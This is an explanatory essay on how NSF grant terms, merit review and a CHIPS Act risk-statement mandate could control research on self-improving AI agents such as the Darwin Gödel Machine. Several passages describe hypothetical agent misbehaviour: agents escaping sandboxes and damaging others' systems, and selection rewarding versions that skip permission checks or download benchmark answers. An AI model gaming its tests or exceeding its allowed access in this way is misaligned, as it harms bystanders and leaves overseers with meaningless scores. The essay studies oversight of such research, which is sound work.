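# NSF grant conditions and the broader impacts criterion as controls on risky AI research

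## What an NSF grant is and which documents bind the university

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) is an independent federal agency that pays for research and education in most fields of science and engineering. Congress created it in 1950. It funds about 3,000 universities, schools, companies and other organisations and runs no laboratories of its own. It supplies about a quarter of the federal support that universities get for basic research. A university that takes an NSF grant accepts many conditions, including rules on how it treats laboratory animals and which airlines its researchers fly with.

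Some university researchers now build AI agents, programs that pursue a task over many steps and choose each step themselves. A few of these agents rewrite their own code or carry out AI research with little supervision. Grant conditions are one way for the government to influence how safely people do this work. NSF already uses them for hazardous biology, but its 2026 rules contain no such condition for AI systems.

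### From proposal to grant

NSF normally makes grants to organisations. A professor, called the principal investigator (PI), writes the proposal and leads the project, but the university submits the proposal. If NSF agrees to pay, the university becomes the recipient, which gets the money and accepts the terms. The PI is not a contracting party. Under NSF's rulebook, the *Proposal & Award Policies & Procedures Guide (PAPPG)* (2024), only an authorised administrator can commit the university. So when a PI ignores a grant condition, the university is in breach.

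In fiscal year 2024 NSF expected to evaluate more than 46,500 proposals and make over 12,900 awards. A program officer, an NSF specialist in the field, manages each proposal and finds reviewers. NSF usually required at least three reviews until December 2025, when it cut the minimum to two. It announced the change in a staff memo, *Updates to Merit Review Processes* (2025), and a week later in a public notice, *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025). One of the two reviews can come from NSF's own staff. The program officer can also recommend a grant based on the written reviews, without a panel discussion.

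The recommendation then goes to the head of the program officer's division, who used to make the final decision in most cases, according to the American Institute of Physics. Since an August 2025 executive order on federal grantmaking, NSF has also required its Chief Science Officer to sign off. The file then goes to a grants officer, and only that officer's approval legally commits federal money. The grants officer also issues all amendments, suspensions and terminations.

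This split matters for a safety condition because the program officer is likely to recognise a risky project but cannot write a binding term into the grant. That power belongs to the grants officer, who has no particular reason to know what a self-modifying program is. Both are also short of colleagues. Cobb (2026), in *NSB Receives Update on NSF Restructuring and Changes to Merit Review*, reported that NSF staffing had fallen to 65 percent of its February 2025 level.

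NSF uses a grant when it expects little involvement in the work. When it wants a say in milestones, as with large research centres, it signs a cooperative agreement instead. NSF's *Grant General Conditions (GC-1)* (2026), the standard terms for grants, give the recipient full responsibility for the conduct of the project, and asking NSF for advice does not reduce that responsibility. NSF accepts no liability for accidents or damage.

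### Which documents bind, and which one wins

Unlike a statute, which applies to everyone within its scope, a grant condition applies only to those who take the grant, so NSF's conditions don't bind a company or hobbyist with no NSF money. Under *Chapter VI*, the part of the PAPPG on awards, a university may refuse an award, and its first request to draw funds normally counts as acceptance. A university that passes part of the grant to a partner must include the relevant terms in its agreement with that partner.

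The university accepts a bundle of six items:

- the award notice, with any special conditions and later amendments;
- general information that federal rules require for every award;
- the budget;
- the general conditions that the notice refers to, which for an ordinary research grant means GC-1;
- the proposal itself;
- any solicitation (a call for proposals on one subject) or other document that the notice incorporates.

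The proposal also binds the university, which agrees to perform the project as proposed. A PI who promises there to keep an AI agent on an isolated machine makes that promise on the university's behalf.

The grant documents draw on two rulebooks, the Uniform Guidance and the PAPPG. The Uniform Guidance (2 CFR Part 200) is the government-wide set of grant rules written by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), and Term 1 of GC-1 makes all of it part of the grant. A section of the PAPPG becomes binding when an award term or the notice refers to it. Term 58 resolves most possible conflicts among these documents.

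| Conflict or gap | What applies |
|---|---|
| A special condition in the award notice against GC-1 | The special condition |
| GC-1 against the PAPPG | GC-1 |
| The Uniform Guidance against the PAPPG | The Uniform Guidance |
| GC-1 is silent on something the Uniform Guidance covers | The Uniform Guidance |
| GC-1 against a solicitation | No fixed answer; the grants officer gives guidance |

Term 58 does not say which document prevails when GC-1 directly conflicts with the Uniform Guidance, presumably because GC-1 is supposed to implement the Guidance. Among NSF's own documents, a special condition is the strongest place to put a safety requirement. A requirement that appears only in a solicitation is weaker because it binds the university only if the award notice incorporates the solicitation, and if it conflicts with GC-1, one official decides whether it applies.

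The 2024 edition of the PAPPG is in force, as amended by two NSF notices. NSF plans to replace it in early 2027 with a new Guidance on Financial Assistance, which is still a draft. Van Deelen (2026) reported in November, in *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now*, that the agency had backed away from matching its rules to a pending OMB proposal.

### A self-improving agent, step by step

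A self-improving agent is an AI system that acts over many steps and changes its own code, training or successor, keeping the changes that raise its measured performance. A well-documented academic example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues built at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the company Sakana AI (*Darwin Gödel Machine*, 2025). It is named after the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are not feasible for real software, so Zhang and colleagues used a test instead.

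Their agent has two layers. Underneath is a commercial language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in most of the experiments, which stays fixed throughout. Around it sits ordinary Python code that gives the model its tools and instructions, and this code is what the agent rewrites. The first version had just two tools, one to run commands on the computer and one to view and edit files. From there the system went through 80 rounds of the same cycle:

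1. It picks a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far. A high score raises an agent's chances, and a large number of existing offspring lowers them. No agent's chance falls to zero.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes one new feature, and writes that feature into its own code. The result is a new agent.
3. The new agent tries ten programming tasks, to check that it can still edit code. In the main experiment, which used a benchmark called SWE-bench, an agent that passes gets 50 more. If it solves over 40 percent of those 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive, it goes on to a total of 200.
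4. Every agent that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, whatever its score. The system discards the rest.

The last step departs a little from the definition above, because the Darwin Gödel Machine also keeps weak versions and is just more likely to pick strong ones as parents. The best agent's line of descent included two versions that scored worse than their own parents, and the system made less progress when the researchers removed the archive and always built on the latest version.

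Over the 80 rounds, the share of tasks the agent solved rose from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on a second benchmark, Polyglot. The agent had given itself finer editing tools and had learned to attempt a task several times and have another model choose the best attempt. When Zhang and colleagues swapped in a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19 percent of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5 percent. So a laboratory that never trains a model can still produce a gain that carries over to a newer model released by someone else.

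The agent could not edit the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. Newer designs loosen this restriction. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), systems such as Hyperagents make the procedure for self-modification editable as well, and *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which alters its own tools while working on a task.

Zhang and colleagues ran everything in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) with time limits and restricted network access, and kept a record of every code change. They reported finding no sign of harmful behaviour, but they were assessing only their own agents on one narrow kind of work. The Vector Institute, Canadian public funders, Schmidt Futures and a private donor funded the research, so an NSF condition would not have applied to it.

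The risks in a less careful laboratory are mostly mundane. The agent runs commands on a real computer. If a graduate student leaves the network open, or leaves a cloud-computing password in a file the agent can read, the agent can delete other people's data, contact outside systems or run up a bill while trying to solve a programming task.

A subtler problem is that the process selects only for the score. If a version of the agent skips a permission check and passes more tests as a result, it will probably have more descendants, and they will inherit the shortcut. Zhang and colleagues warn that self-improvement could amplify such faults over generations when the benchmark does not measure safety. They also expect the code to get harder for people to understand. A supervisor with forty new machine-written versions to review may not read them closely.

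Then there is release. Academic groups publish their code, and the next user can run it without the sandbox.

### What the 58 terms cover

GC-1 is the natural place to look for a rule against any of this. The current edition took effect on 31 July 2026. It covers grants to universities, non-profits, most companies, and state, local and tribal governments, but not cooperative agreements, fellowships to individuals or two small-business programmes. Its 58 numbered terms fall roughly into these groups.

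| Subject | Term numbers |
|---|---|
| Costs, payments, purchasing, travel, equipment and taxes | 2–13, 15, 21, 22, 27, 30, 44–46, 55 |
| Responsibility, reporting, registration, audit, termination and conflicts between documents | 1, 14, 16, 19, 20, 23, 31–34, 47, 57, 58 |
| Publications, copyright, patents and technology transfer | 24–26, 28, 29 |
| People: harassment, discrimination, research ethics training, whistleblowers, conflicts of interest, students and postdocs | 17, 18, 35, 42, 43, 49, 52, 53 |
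| Classifiable information, data breaches, undisclosed funding, foreign ties and banned telecoms equipment | 36, 48, 50, 51, 54, 56 |
| Animals, recombinant or synthetic DNA, pollution, human subjects and dual-use biology | 37–41 |

None of the 58 concerns the safety of an AI system, and neither do the three closing items on liability, sharing of results and permits abroad. The phrase "artificial intelligence" appears nowhere in the document. The December 2025 notice does mention AI in its definition of research misconduct, where NSF makes clear that fabricating data or plagiarising with an AI tool still counts.

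Some general terms could apply to risky AI research. Term 14 requires the university to tell NSF promptly about problems that will affect its ability to meet the project's objectives. The university might not have to report an agent that escaped its sandbox and damaged a stranger's server if the research stayed on schedule. Term 2 requires NSF's approval for a change in a project's objectives or scope. This might apply to a PI who turned an ordinary software project into one on self-improving software, though the PI could argue that only the method had changed. Term 48 covers leaks of personal data, whatever caused them.

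In Item 60, by contrast, NSF encourages recipients to share their software. It allows exceptions to protect individuals' rights, the validity of results, collections and investigators' legitimate interests, but does not list danger to the public as a reason for an exception.

Term 41, on dual-use research, is the closest thing to a model for a grant condition on risky AI research. It covers biological research that others could readily misuse to cause serious harm, and it both limits what NSF will fund and imposes duties on the university.

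### The four tools

NSF has four ways to influence how a project handles risk, and they differ mainly in how much they bind.

The weakest control is the review of proposals. Reviewers judge each proposal on its intellectual merit and its broader impacts, meaning its potential to benefit society. The National Science Board, which sets NSF's policies, approves these criteria. Reviewers can give a lower rating to a project they think is reckless, but the criteria create no duties once NSF has made the grant.

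NSF's *Chapter I*, the PAPPG's guide to funding opportunities, distinguishes solicitations from broad programme descriptions, which rely on the standard instructions and criteria. A solicitation can change those instructions for one subject, and applicants must follow it. NSF could therefore use one to ask for a containment plan from everyone who applies for money to build AI agents. However, Stone (2026), in *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*, announced in September that the agency was consolidating and simplifying its funding calls.

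Term 18 requires a university to have a plan to teach responsible and ethical conduct of research to the students, postdocs and faculty whom NSF pays to do research, so training already reaches almost everyone in the laboratory. The university writes the plan, and NSF may ask to see it. The term requires training and oversight but has no rules on how to run a particular experiment.

Award terms bind the university most strongly, because NSF can suspend or terminate a grant if the university breaks one. A grants officer can attach a special condition to a single award, or the agency can add a numbered term to GC-1 and reach thousands of grants. NSF revises GC-1 routinely and issued four editions between October 2024 and July 2026. Each edition covers new grants, and older ones only when they receive more money. Reaching older grants this way is becoming less common, since the December 2025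 memo tells program officers to prefer standard grants, which fix the sum at the start and promise no further funding.

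## The broader impacts criterion and whether reviewers can use it against a risky project

NSF reviews proposals on two criteria. Intellectual merit is a project's potential to advance knowledge, and broader impacts is its potential to benefit society and help bring about "specific, desired societal outcomes". This definition comes from the 2023 edition of *Chapter III*, the part of NSF's PAPPG on proposal review, and NSF still used it on its web page *How We Make Funding Decisions* in July 2026. A proposal must address both criteria, and neither is sufficient by itself.

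The broader impacts criterion gives reviewers less basis for objecting to a dangerous experiment than its name suggests, because its definition covers only good effects on society. The definition leaves out the risk that a self-improving agent might escape its sandbox and damage strangers' computers. In its statement of the criteria, NSF never instructs reviewers to look for harm and subtract it from the benefit.

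### Where the wording comes from

NSF had one review criterion in 1951, five in 1967, eleven in 1974 and four in 1981, according to a timeline in the National Science Board's *NSF Merit Review for a Changing Landscape* (2026), a set of briefing slides. The current two criteria date from a task force that the Board and NSF ran from 1995 to 1997. *Making Judgments About Grant Proposals* (2010), a short history of these changes, traces them to NSF's need to choose among far more good proposals than it can fund. The broader impacts criterion seems to have begun as a way to rank good projects, not to screen out dangerous ones.

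The early guidance already concerned only benefits. The version on the University of Vermont's *NSF review criteria* page lists teaching, the participation of under-represented groups, research infrastructure, the spread of results and benefits to society as considerations for reviewers. In a 1999 *Important Notice*, Rita Colwell, then NSF's director, described these considerations as suggestions, not all of which would apply to a given proposal. In 2002 NSF began requiring PIs to address each criterion in a separate statement.

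Congress wrote the broader impacts criterion into law in the America COMPETES Reauthorization Act of 2010 and revised its goals in 2017. In a request for public comment, NSF (2024) accordingly called both criteria "statutory". Kimmerling, Vernon and colleagues, who work on science policy, set out the seven goals in August 2026:

- economic competitiveness;
- the health and welfare of the American public;
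- national defence;
- partnerships between universities and industry;
- a better-trained workforce in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM);
- public scientific literacy and engagement;
- wider participation in STEM by women and under-represented groups.

None of the seven goals is to prevent harm from the research itself. The closest is health and welfare, since a project that endangers the public hardly advances its welfare. But a proposal does not have to serve all seven goals, and NSF also gives PIs credit for activities that merely accompany the research. A PI who plans a good summer school for teachers therefore has a strong broader impacts section, even if the project's agent could cause harm.

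The examples in NSF's guidance are not exhaustive. The University of Utah's *NSF Merit Review Criteria & Funding Priorities* page, for instance, lists societal well-being and infrastructure as desired outcomes and allows for others. A PI who develops better sandboxes and gives them away can therefore claim a benefit to society. A PI who uses no sandbox gets no such credit, but the text provides no penalty either.

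### Can "benefit" mean net benefit?

A reviewer determined to object could argue that the criterion counts harms as well as benefits. In ordinary speech, a medicine that cures a rash but causes liver failure does not benefit the patient, and by the same logic a project that produces a useful programming tool but wrecks a hospital's network does not benefit society. The phrase "desired societal outcomes" supports this reading a little, since a wrecked hospital network is not a desired outcome. NSF's legal mission also includes advancing the national health, prosperity and welfare, and a criterion meant to serve that mission should presumably not reward work that harms them.

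The argument that reviewers can't use the criterion against a risky project rests mostly on NSF's wording. Reviewers assess a project's *potential* to benefit society, and a project can have large potential for both good and harm. NSF provides no method for weighing one against the other. It also treats broader impacts partly as a property of its whole portfolio, since one of its review principles is that projects "in the aggregate" should contribute to society's goals. Where NSF wants someone to consider danger, it has written separate instructions. The table of contents of the current PAPPG lists special sections for proposals involving human subjects, live vertebrate animals and dual-use life science, but none for AI systems.

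NSF's use of the word "risk" doesn't help a reviewer who objects to a dangerous project. On its funding-decisions page, NSF allows staff to favour a project with potential for transformational advances, "perhaps high risk", but the risk there is that the science fails. NSF also has a risk-based framework for checking applicants before an award, but its pre-award reviews cover the budget, the organisation's finances and its accounting system, so a university can pass them even if an AI agent is running uncontrolled on its network.

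The net-benefit reading is reasonable, but a program officer could just as reasonably reject it. The five questions that NSF has reviewers consider for both intellectual merit and broader impacts are a better basis for an objection, which a reviewer can raise under either criterion.

| Question, in brief | Where a safety objection could fit |
|---|---|
| What is the potential to advance knowledge, or to benefit society? | Only if "benefit" means benefit minus harm |
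| How creative, original or potentially transformative are the ideas? | Nowhere; a new way for an agent to rewrite itself counts in the project's favour |
| Is the plan "well-reasoned, well-organized, and based on a sound rationale", with a way to assess success? | The plan has no containment, or cannot distinguish a real gain from a shortcut |
| How well qualified is the team? | Nobody on it has run an agent in isolation before |
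| Are the resources adequate? | The laboratory has no isolated machines, or nobody with time to read the agent's changes |

The third question is the most useful. It is hard to call a plan well-reasoned if it gives a program that edits itself an open internet connection and shared passwords. The question is only about whether the plan will achieve its scientific aim, and a plan can do that and still endanger outsiders, but in this field danger and scientific flaws often occur together. An agent with unrestricted network access might download the answers to its own benchmark, which would make its rising scores meaningless. An agent that gains points by skipping a permission check is hazardous, and its score is a bad measurement. The existing rules therefore give a reviewer good grounds to describe the danger as a flaw in the experiment.

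The approach works less well for harm that arrives after the project ends. Suppose the experiment is well contained, but the PI plans to publish a working self-improving agent that anyone can run without the containment. The research plan is sound, the team is qualified and the machines are adequate. Only the first question remains, the project's potential to benefit society, and publication counts there as a benefit.

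### The Board's report and its staff survey

In 2022 the National Science Board and NSF set up a commission to examine merit review. Reed (2025), who chaired the Board at the time, wrote in *Merit Review* that the commission spent three years studying a decade of proposal data and outcomes. The commission also reviewed the relevant legislation, surveyed NSF staff, held focus groups and listening sessions, and asked for public comment, according to *National Science Board Convenes* (2026) by FABBS, a federation of behavioural and brain science societies.

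The Board published the result, *Merit Review for a Changing Landscape*, on 17 December 2025. The Board supported expert review and both criteria, and wanted program officers to have as much say as possible. Its main complaint about the criteria was that people found broader impacts hard to interpret and tended to treat it as secondary.

The evidence is a survey of NSF staff reported by the National Science Board. In it, 61 percent of respondents gave more weight to intellectual merit, 34 percent weighted the two criteria equally and 5 percent gave more weight to broader impacts. On a separate question, 96 percent said it was clear how to assess intellectual merit, and 53 percent said the same of broader impacts. The samples were 204 and 232 people, apparently in that order. If so, about ten respondents gave more weight to broader impacts.

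These are self-reports by staff, and the outside reviewers who write most reviews may behave differently. The 61 percent did not admit to breaking a rule, since NSF requires "full consideration" of both criteria but does not fix their weights. Neither result shows how staff treat a proposal that might cause harm.

Still, a safety objection probably gets a closer reading if the reviewer presents it under intellectual merit, as a defect in the research plan. Most of these staff give broader impacts less weight, and nearly half are unsure how to judge it.

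Kimmerling and colleagues say that, at worst, people treat the broader impacts criterion as a box to tick, usually with an outreach exercise unconnected to the research, or as a tie-breaker between proposals of similar scientific quality. They want reviewers to score broader impacts separately from intellectual merit. At present a reviewer comments on both but gives one overall rating, from Excellent to Poor, so even with access to the ratings, it would be difficult to work out how much reviewers had marked a proposal down for its effects on society.

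The commission's best-known proposal was to rename the criterion "Societal Benefits". For most purposes the new name would only clarify the criterion, but it would slightly weaken a safety objection. Impacts can be good or bad, so the present name leaves some room for the claim that reviewers should consider both, whereas "benefits" covers only the good ones. The Board recommended only that NSF "pursue" the change, perhaps because the old name is in the statute.

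The National Science Board's recommendation to recruit more reviewers from industry might also help, since many of the people who run AI agents at scale now work there. Only just over half of the staff in the Board's survey agreed that NSF's reviewers were representative enough, according to its April briefing.

### What NSF has done with the recommendations

The rules have changed little so far. In February 2026 NSF's chief management officer, Micah Cheatham, told the Board that the report would inform the agency's reforms, starting with new conflict-of-interest rules for reviewers. Cobb reported that the agency was starting there because it was struggling to find reviewers in small fields and fast-moving technologies. Research on self-improving agents fits both descriptions, or did until recently.

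On 24 April the Trump administration dismissed all 22 members of the Board, as the American Educational Research Association reported in *President Trump Dismisses Members of the National Science Board* (2026). Those members had written the recommendations and would have had to adopt them.

NSF published the Draft GFA, its planned replacement for the PAPPG, in June. Kimmerling and colleagues compared it with the report. The draft kept both criteria and endorsed a broad pool of reviewers, but it left out the Board's language on addressing both criteria "equally and transparently". It also removed the possibility of "other criteria", which could matter to anyone hoping to add a safety criterion to a funding call.

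A revised version followed on 28 October, after more than 3,000 comments. FASEB (2026), a federation of biomedical research societies, welcomed the revision in a letter of 24 November for reaffirming the established review process. The comment period closed on 27 November.

### One proposal, two reviewers

Suppose a PI asks NSF for three years of funding to build an agent on top of a commercial language model. The agent will rewrite its own tools over many rounds and keep the versions that solve more programming tasks. It will run on a department cluster with internet access. For broader impacts, the PI promises free software, a new graduate course and a summer workshop for high-school students.

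The first reviewer rates the proposal Excellent. The second likes the science but rates the proposal Fair, explaining that the PI has not said what the agent can reach on the network, where the laboratory keeps its passwords, or who will read the code the agent writes.

Somebody noticed the missing containment partly by luck, and the cut from three required reviews to two has made noticing such a problem less likely. If one in five suitable reviewers would spot it (an invented figure), the chance that at least one does is 49 percent with three reviewers and 36 percent with two. In rare cases an NSF employee writes one of the two reviews, and if that employee misses the problem, the outside reviewer has a 20 percent chance of spotting it.

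The program officer now decides what happens. NSF treats outside reviews as information for the officer, so the ratings do not settle the matter. The staff memo that lowered the minimum also widened the officer's discretion (NSF, 2025). An officer can skip the panel both to decline a low-scoring proposal and to recommend an award, though one Excellent and one Fair is not obviously a low score. Panellists also lost the right to ask for a discussion of proposals handled this way, so the worried reviewer cannot force a discussion of the sandbox.

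A careful officer would probably send this proposal to a panel. According to FASEB, NSF's biology directorate uses panel discussions for proposals whose scores vary, though an AI project would normally go to the computer science directorate, which may work differently. The objection is most likely to succeed in a panel discussion, because the second reviewer can explain it, and a panellist who has run agents may agree that the omission is serious or point out that an isolated network would cost very little.

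NSF wants most panel summaries to be three to five sentences long and does not require them to comment on the individual criteria. The summary should note significant differences of opinion, so it ought to mention the safety objection, but possibly in only half a sentence. The full objection remains in the second reviewer's own review.

The officer has four realistic options.

- **Decline.** The officer can accept the objection and turn the proposal down. Money is short, and a proposal with a Fair rating is easy to drop.
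- **Fund it as it stands.** The officer can decide that the scientific case outweighs the objection, or that any competent laboratory will use a sandbox anyway.
- **Ask the PI for a fix.** This used to be a matter of course in some programmes. The 2025 memo officially discourages officers from negotiating before an award except where they need to in order to make a funding decision or ensure compliance with law, regulation and NSF policy. It also bars local practices that require PIs to respond to reviews. Since NSF has no policy on containing AI agents, compliance is no excuse. But an officer can honestly conclude that the decision depends on where the agent will run, and ask.
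- **Seek a special condition.** The officer can ask the grants officer to write containment into the award notice.

The third option takes little effort and is effective if the officer asks for an amendment to the proposal itself, which binds the university, rather than an answer by email, which may carry little weight later. NSF has to request the amendment because the PI can't easily volunteer one. Under the 2023 edition of Chapter III, a PI could replace part of a proposal after the deadline only to correct a technical problem.

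Stone announced in September 2026 that NSF would try "Golden Tickets", which are meant to rescue unusual ideas by letting a single reviewer champion a proposal that the panel as a whole might reject. In this example, the first reviewer might use a ticket to get the proposal past a sceptical panel, while the second could only object in writing.

If the officer recommends an award, a more senior official reviews the recommendation. In older guides, it goes to a division director, but NSF has been dissolving its divisions into clusters of sections and making career directorate heads responsible for grant decisions, according to the American Educational Research Association's *NSF Unveils Reorganization and Updates to Merit Review Criteria* (2026). Under the October draft, the role belongs to a "supervisory senior scientist". Whoever holds it can refuse the recommendation or send it back with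 questions. The Chief Science Officer then decides whether to sign off. A senior official who shared the second reviewer's concern could stop the award at either stage, but nobody at this level is specifically assigned to look for hazards in AI research.

Giving NSF officials more power to veto risky projects would be controversial. Neely (2026) reported that FASEB had urged NSF to keep peer review as the main basis for awards and to limit the role of senior leaders and risk reviews. Scientific societies have reason to fear that officials would use such a veto for political ends, though it would also be useful against a reckless experiment.

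Whatever the outcome, the PI receives the reviews, without the reviewers' names, and the panel summary if there was one. This feedback may be the most common way for a safety objection to have an effect. A sensible PI who reads that a reviewer found the network plan alarming may well fix it, though nothing obliges them to.

### What carries over into the grant

The reviews are not part of the award, so the second reviewer's objection does not bind the university unless it led to a change to the proposal or a special condition on the award.

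Promises in the proposal carry over into the funded project. In the 2023 edition of Chapter III, NSF holds PIs accountable for the activities they describe, and expects each project to have clear goals, specific activities and a plan to document the results. A PI reports on the project every year and at the end, and writes a separate summary of its outcomes for the public. In the example, the PI must account for the course and the summer workshop. If the proposal also promised isolated machines and human review of every self-modification, the PI would have to account for those too. Anyone can normally get a copy of a successful proposal through a Freedom of Information Act request, minus private and proprietary material, and could compare its promises with the published research.

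NSF considers it unlikely that evaluating a small activity in isolation will be meaningful, and it prefers to assess broader impacts across many projects. This makes sense for summer workshops, whose effects add up, but it weakens the reporting on containment, where a single failure can matter more than a hundred successes.

NSF's *Chapter II* requires a PI who has had NSF support in the past five years to describe the results of an earlier award in a new proposal, with separate headings for intellectual merit and broader impacts, and to list products such as software and models. A PI with several awards reports only on the one most closely related to the new proposal. Reviewers can then ask whether an AI agent built under that award stayed in its sandbox, but they will be relying on the PI's own account.

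## Requiring applicants to state and reduce the risks of their research

In section 10343 of the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act, Congress told NSF to make applicants write about the harm their research might do to society. NSF had until 9 August 2024 to add this requirement to its proposal instructions, but more than two years later there is no sign that it has.

### What Congress told NSF to require

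The section, now in the U.S. Code under the heading "Research ethics", requires NSF's director to revise the proposal instructions so that applicants include "ethical and societal considerations" wherever these apply. The director must then evaluate what applicants write, along with any relevant reviewer comments, and let it affect the award decision "as deemed necessary". NSF must also consult outsiders and write clear guidance on what counts as a readily foreseeable or quantifiable risk.

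Congress was much looser about what applicants have to write. They "may include, as appropriate":

- any readily foreseeable or quantifiable risks to society, including ways the research could lead to technologies that cause significant harm, whether or not anyone intends it;
- instead of that, an assertion that no such risks are apparent;
- technical or social ways to reduce the risks and, where appropriate, a plan for carrying them out;
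- partnerships that could help reduce harm and increase the benefits.

An applicant therefore has to address the subject, but could probably do so in one sentence saying that no risk is apparent. Nothing in the section requires applicants to reduce the risks they name. A member of Congress who worked on the Act wrote in *CHIPS and Science Opens a Door for Society* (Issues in Science and Technology) that its ethics provisions were meant to "empower scientists and engineers" to consider the implications of their work, which sounds more like encouraging reflection than blocking research.

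Even so, the section would cover harm that occurs after a project ends, which the broader impacts criterion leaves out. If a PI plans to publish a self-improving agent, the statement should discuss how the agent could be misused. In the neighbouring section, on broader impacts, Congress asked for an outside assessment of how NSF applies the criterion, and for training and tools. That Congress dealt with harm in a separate section is some evidence against reading "benefit" in the criterion as benefit minus harm.

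"Significant societal harm" is a high threshold, and a PI might argue that an agent that deletes a neighbouring laboratory's files does not reach it. "Readily foreseeable" is easier to meet, at least for this kind of research. Zhang and colleagues published warnings about the Darwin Gödel Machine, so a PI who proposes a similar system can hardly claim that no risk is apparent.

Congress only requires the director to "encourage" grant recipients to update their account of risks and benefits in their annual reports, so recipients are free not to. This is a weakness for research on self-improving agents, because the agent running in year three may have little in common with the one in the proposal.

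### What NSF has done

NSF first sought advice through its *Request for Information on the CHIPS and Science Act Section 10343* (2024), published on 27 August 2024, eighteen days after the deadline for carrying out that section. People could answer any of seven questions on an online form, in up to 4,000 characters each. NSF later extended the closing date from 15 November to 13 December. In the sixth question, NSF asked how it could put these considerations into the proposal instructions and merit review, and what problems might follow. The heads of ten NSF directorates and offices signed the letter announcing the request. They undertook only that NSF would use the answers, at its discretion, to inform future programmes and funding. NSF has since archived the letter.

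Respondents understood the task in different ways. FASEB (2024) suggested adding safety and security to the existing training in responsible conduct of research, and possibly requiring key people on grants to complete it. A group at Stanford University wanted NSF to change the proposal itself.

So far NSF has not required applicants to state and reduce the risks of their research. In the current PAPPG, NSF tells PIs to explain what they want to do, why, how, how they will know if they succeed, and "what benefits could accrue". The one-page project summary also covers only benefits. The administrator who submits the proposal must make nine certifications for the university. One concerns dual-use biology, but none concerns the wider harm that other kinds of research might do.

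The agency did carry out other parts of the same Act. NSF's summary of changes to the 2024 PAPPG lists a new annual report on foreign funding, which comes from section 10339B. A certification about foreign talent-recruitment programmes comes from section 10632.

That edition came out before the deadline for section 10343, so the next natural opportunity was a draft PAPPG that NSF released in December 2024. COGR (2025), an association of more than 220 research universities and affiliated institutions, reviewed the draft in detail. It objected to putting the NSF logo on equipment that cost $150,000 or more and to an ambiguous deadline for research security training, but it did not comment on a risk statement. Since COGR objected to the logos, it would surely have objected to a new requirement for applicants in every field of science, so the draft almost certainly didn't contain one.

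NSF later deferred that draft and, according to slides from NSF (2026), used it as the starting point for the Draft GFA. FASEB traced many of the changes in the June 2026 version to the OMB proposal and others to executive orders, including one on the safety of biological research. FASEB's list of the October revisions it welcomed in November also does not mention a risk statement. This evidence is indirect because it comes from comments on the drafts, but all of it suggests that the drafts do not require a risk statement.

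NSF's reason for stopping is unclear. The change of administration about five weeks after the comment period closed may be most of the explanation. Section 10343 contains no penalty for missing the deadline.

The omission matters for program officers as well as applicants. If the instructions required a statement of foreseeable risks, an officer could send back an empty one, because compliance is one of the few reasons NSF still lets officers negotiate before an award.

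### Stanford's review panel

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review, which began in 2020, is the closest trial of what Congress described. It deals with risks to people outside a study, whereas universities' existing institutional review boards protect the participants. Its main partner is the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which gives internal grants for AI research and does not release the money until the researchers have completed the review. Stanford HAI (2024) described how the review works in a reply to NSF's request.

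1. The researchers submit a short statement with their grant application. A template prompts them to describe what could go wrong, who could be affected, and what they will do about each risk.
2. A panel of scholars from several fields reads the statement. The panel comments on whether the proposed precautions are suitable, asks for missing details about the project, and adds risks that the researchers overlooked.
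3. The researchers reply. They may change the design of the study, promise further precautions or consult more of the people whom the work will affect.
4. The exchange continues until the panel is satisfied. If no feasible precaution is enough, the panel explains to the researchers why it thinks the risks outweigh the benefits, and informs the funder.
5. The funder releases the money once the process is complete.

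By November 2024 the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers, which together accounted for more than $67 million.

*Ethics and Society Review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) evaluates the panel's first year, in which it reviewed 41 proposals. The panel sent back all six large ones and ten of the 35 small ones, three of them more than once, and eventually supported every project. In a survey of the researchers, 58 percent said the review had influenced the design of their project. Few people answered, so the margin of error runs from 37 to 77 percent. Everyone who replied was willing to submit future projects to the panel, but this is weaker evidence of approval than it seems, since Stanford researchers must do so to get the money.

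In one case, the exchange with the panel led a team to examine a risk more closely. The team planned an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. Examples in the template led the researchers to realise that someone could use it to design poisons. They promised to publicise the tool's intended uses and monitor how people used it. The panel thought these measures were not enough because the tool would be too attractive to malicious users. The team then consulted federal policymakers, people in industry and other scientists, decided that the existing guidance was inadequate, and asked the panel for more help. The panel later developed a framework for dealing with the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

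The panel's record is less reassuring about self-improving agents. Stanford HAI's staff coded the risks that came up in each project. Bias appeared in 80 percent of projects, deliberate misuse in 61 percent, worsening inequality in 60 percent, privacy in 45 percent, and errors or malfunctions of the tool in 34 percent. Most of these problems arise when the public uses a finished product. An agent that gets out of its sandbox is a hazard of the experiment itself, and a panel used to medical software and classroom chatbots might overlook it. NSF would need at least one panellist who has run such systems.

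Stanford HAI recommended that NSF extend the broader impacts section to cover possible harms. It also wanted reviewers to consider whether the project could harm society, whether the plan includes a way to detect harm, and whether the team is qualified to assess and reduce it. HAI thought adding one or two people to an existing panel would probably take less time than creating a separate process. But NSF now requires less outside review than it did when HAI made these recommendations.

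An obvious objection is that this kind of review would be hard to scale, since Stanford's panel has averaged about 30 proposals a year and NSF handles tens of thousands. NSF could avoid most of the work by reviewing only projects that involve self-modifying software, and only when a program officer already intends to recommend the award.

### A text box at a machine-learning conference

The organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, introduced a much lighter requirement in 2020. Every paper had to include a statement of its broader impact, which was supposed to cover harms as well as benefits. Researchers with purely theoretical papers could write that they foresaw no consequences for society. The organisers promised not to reject a paper because of the statement alone.

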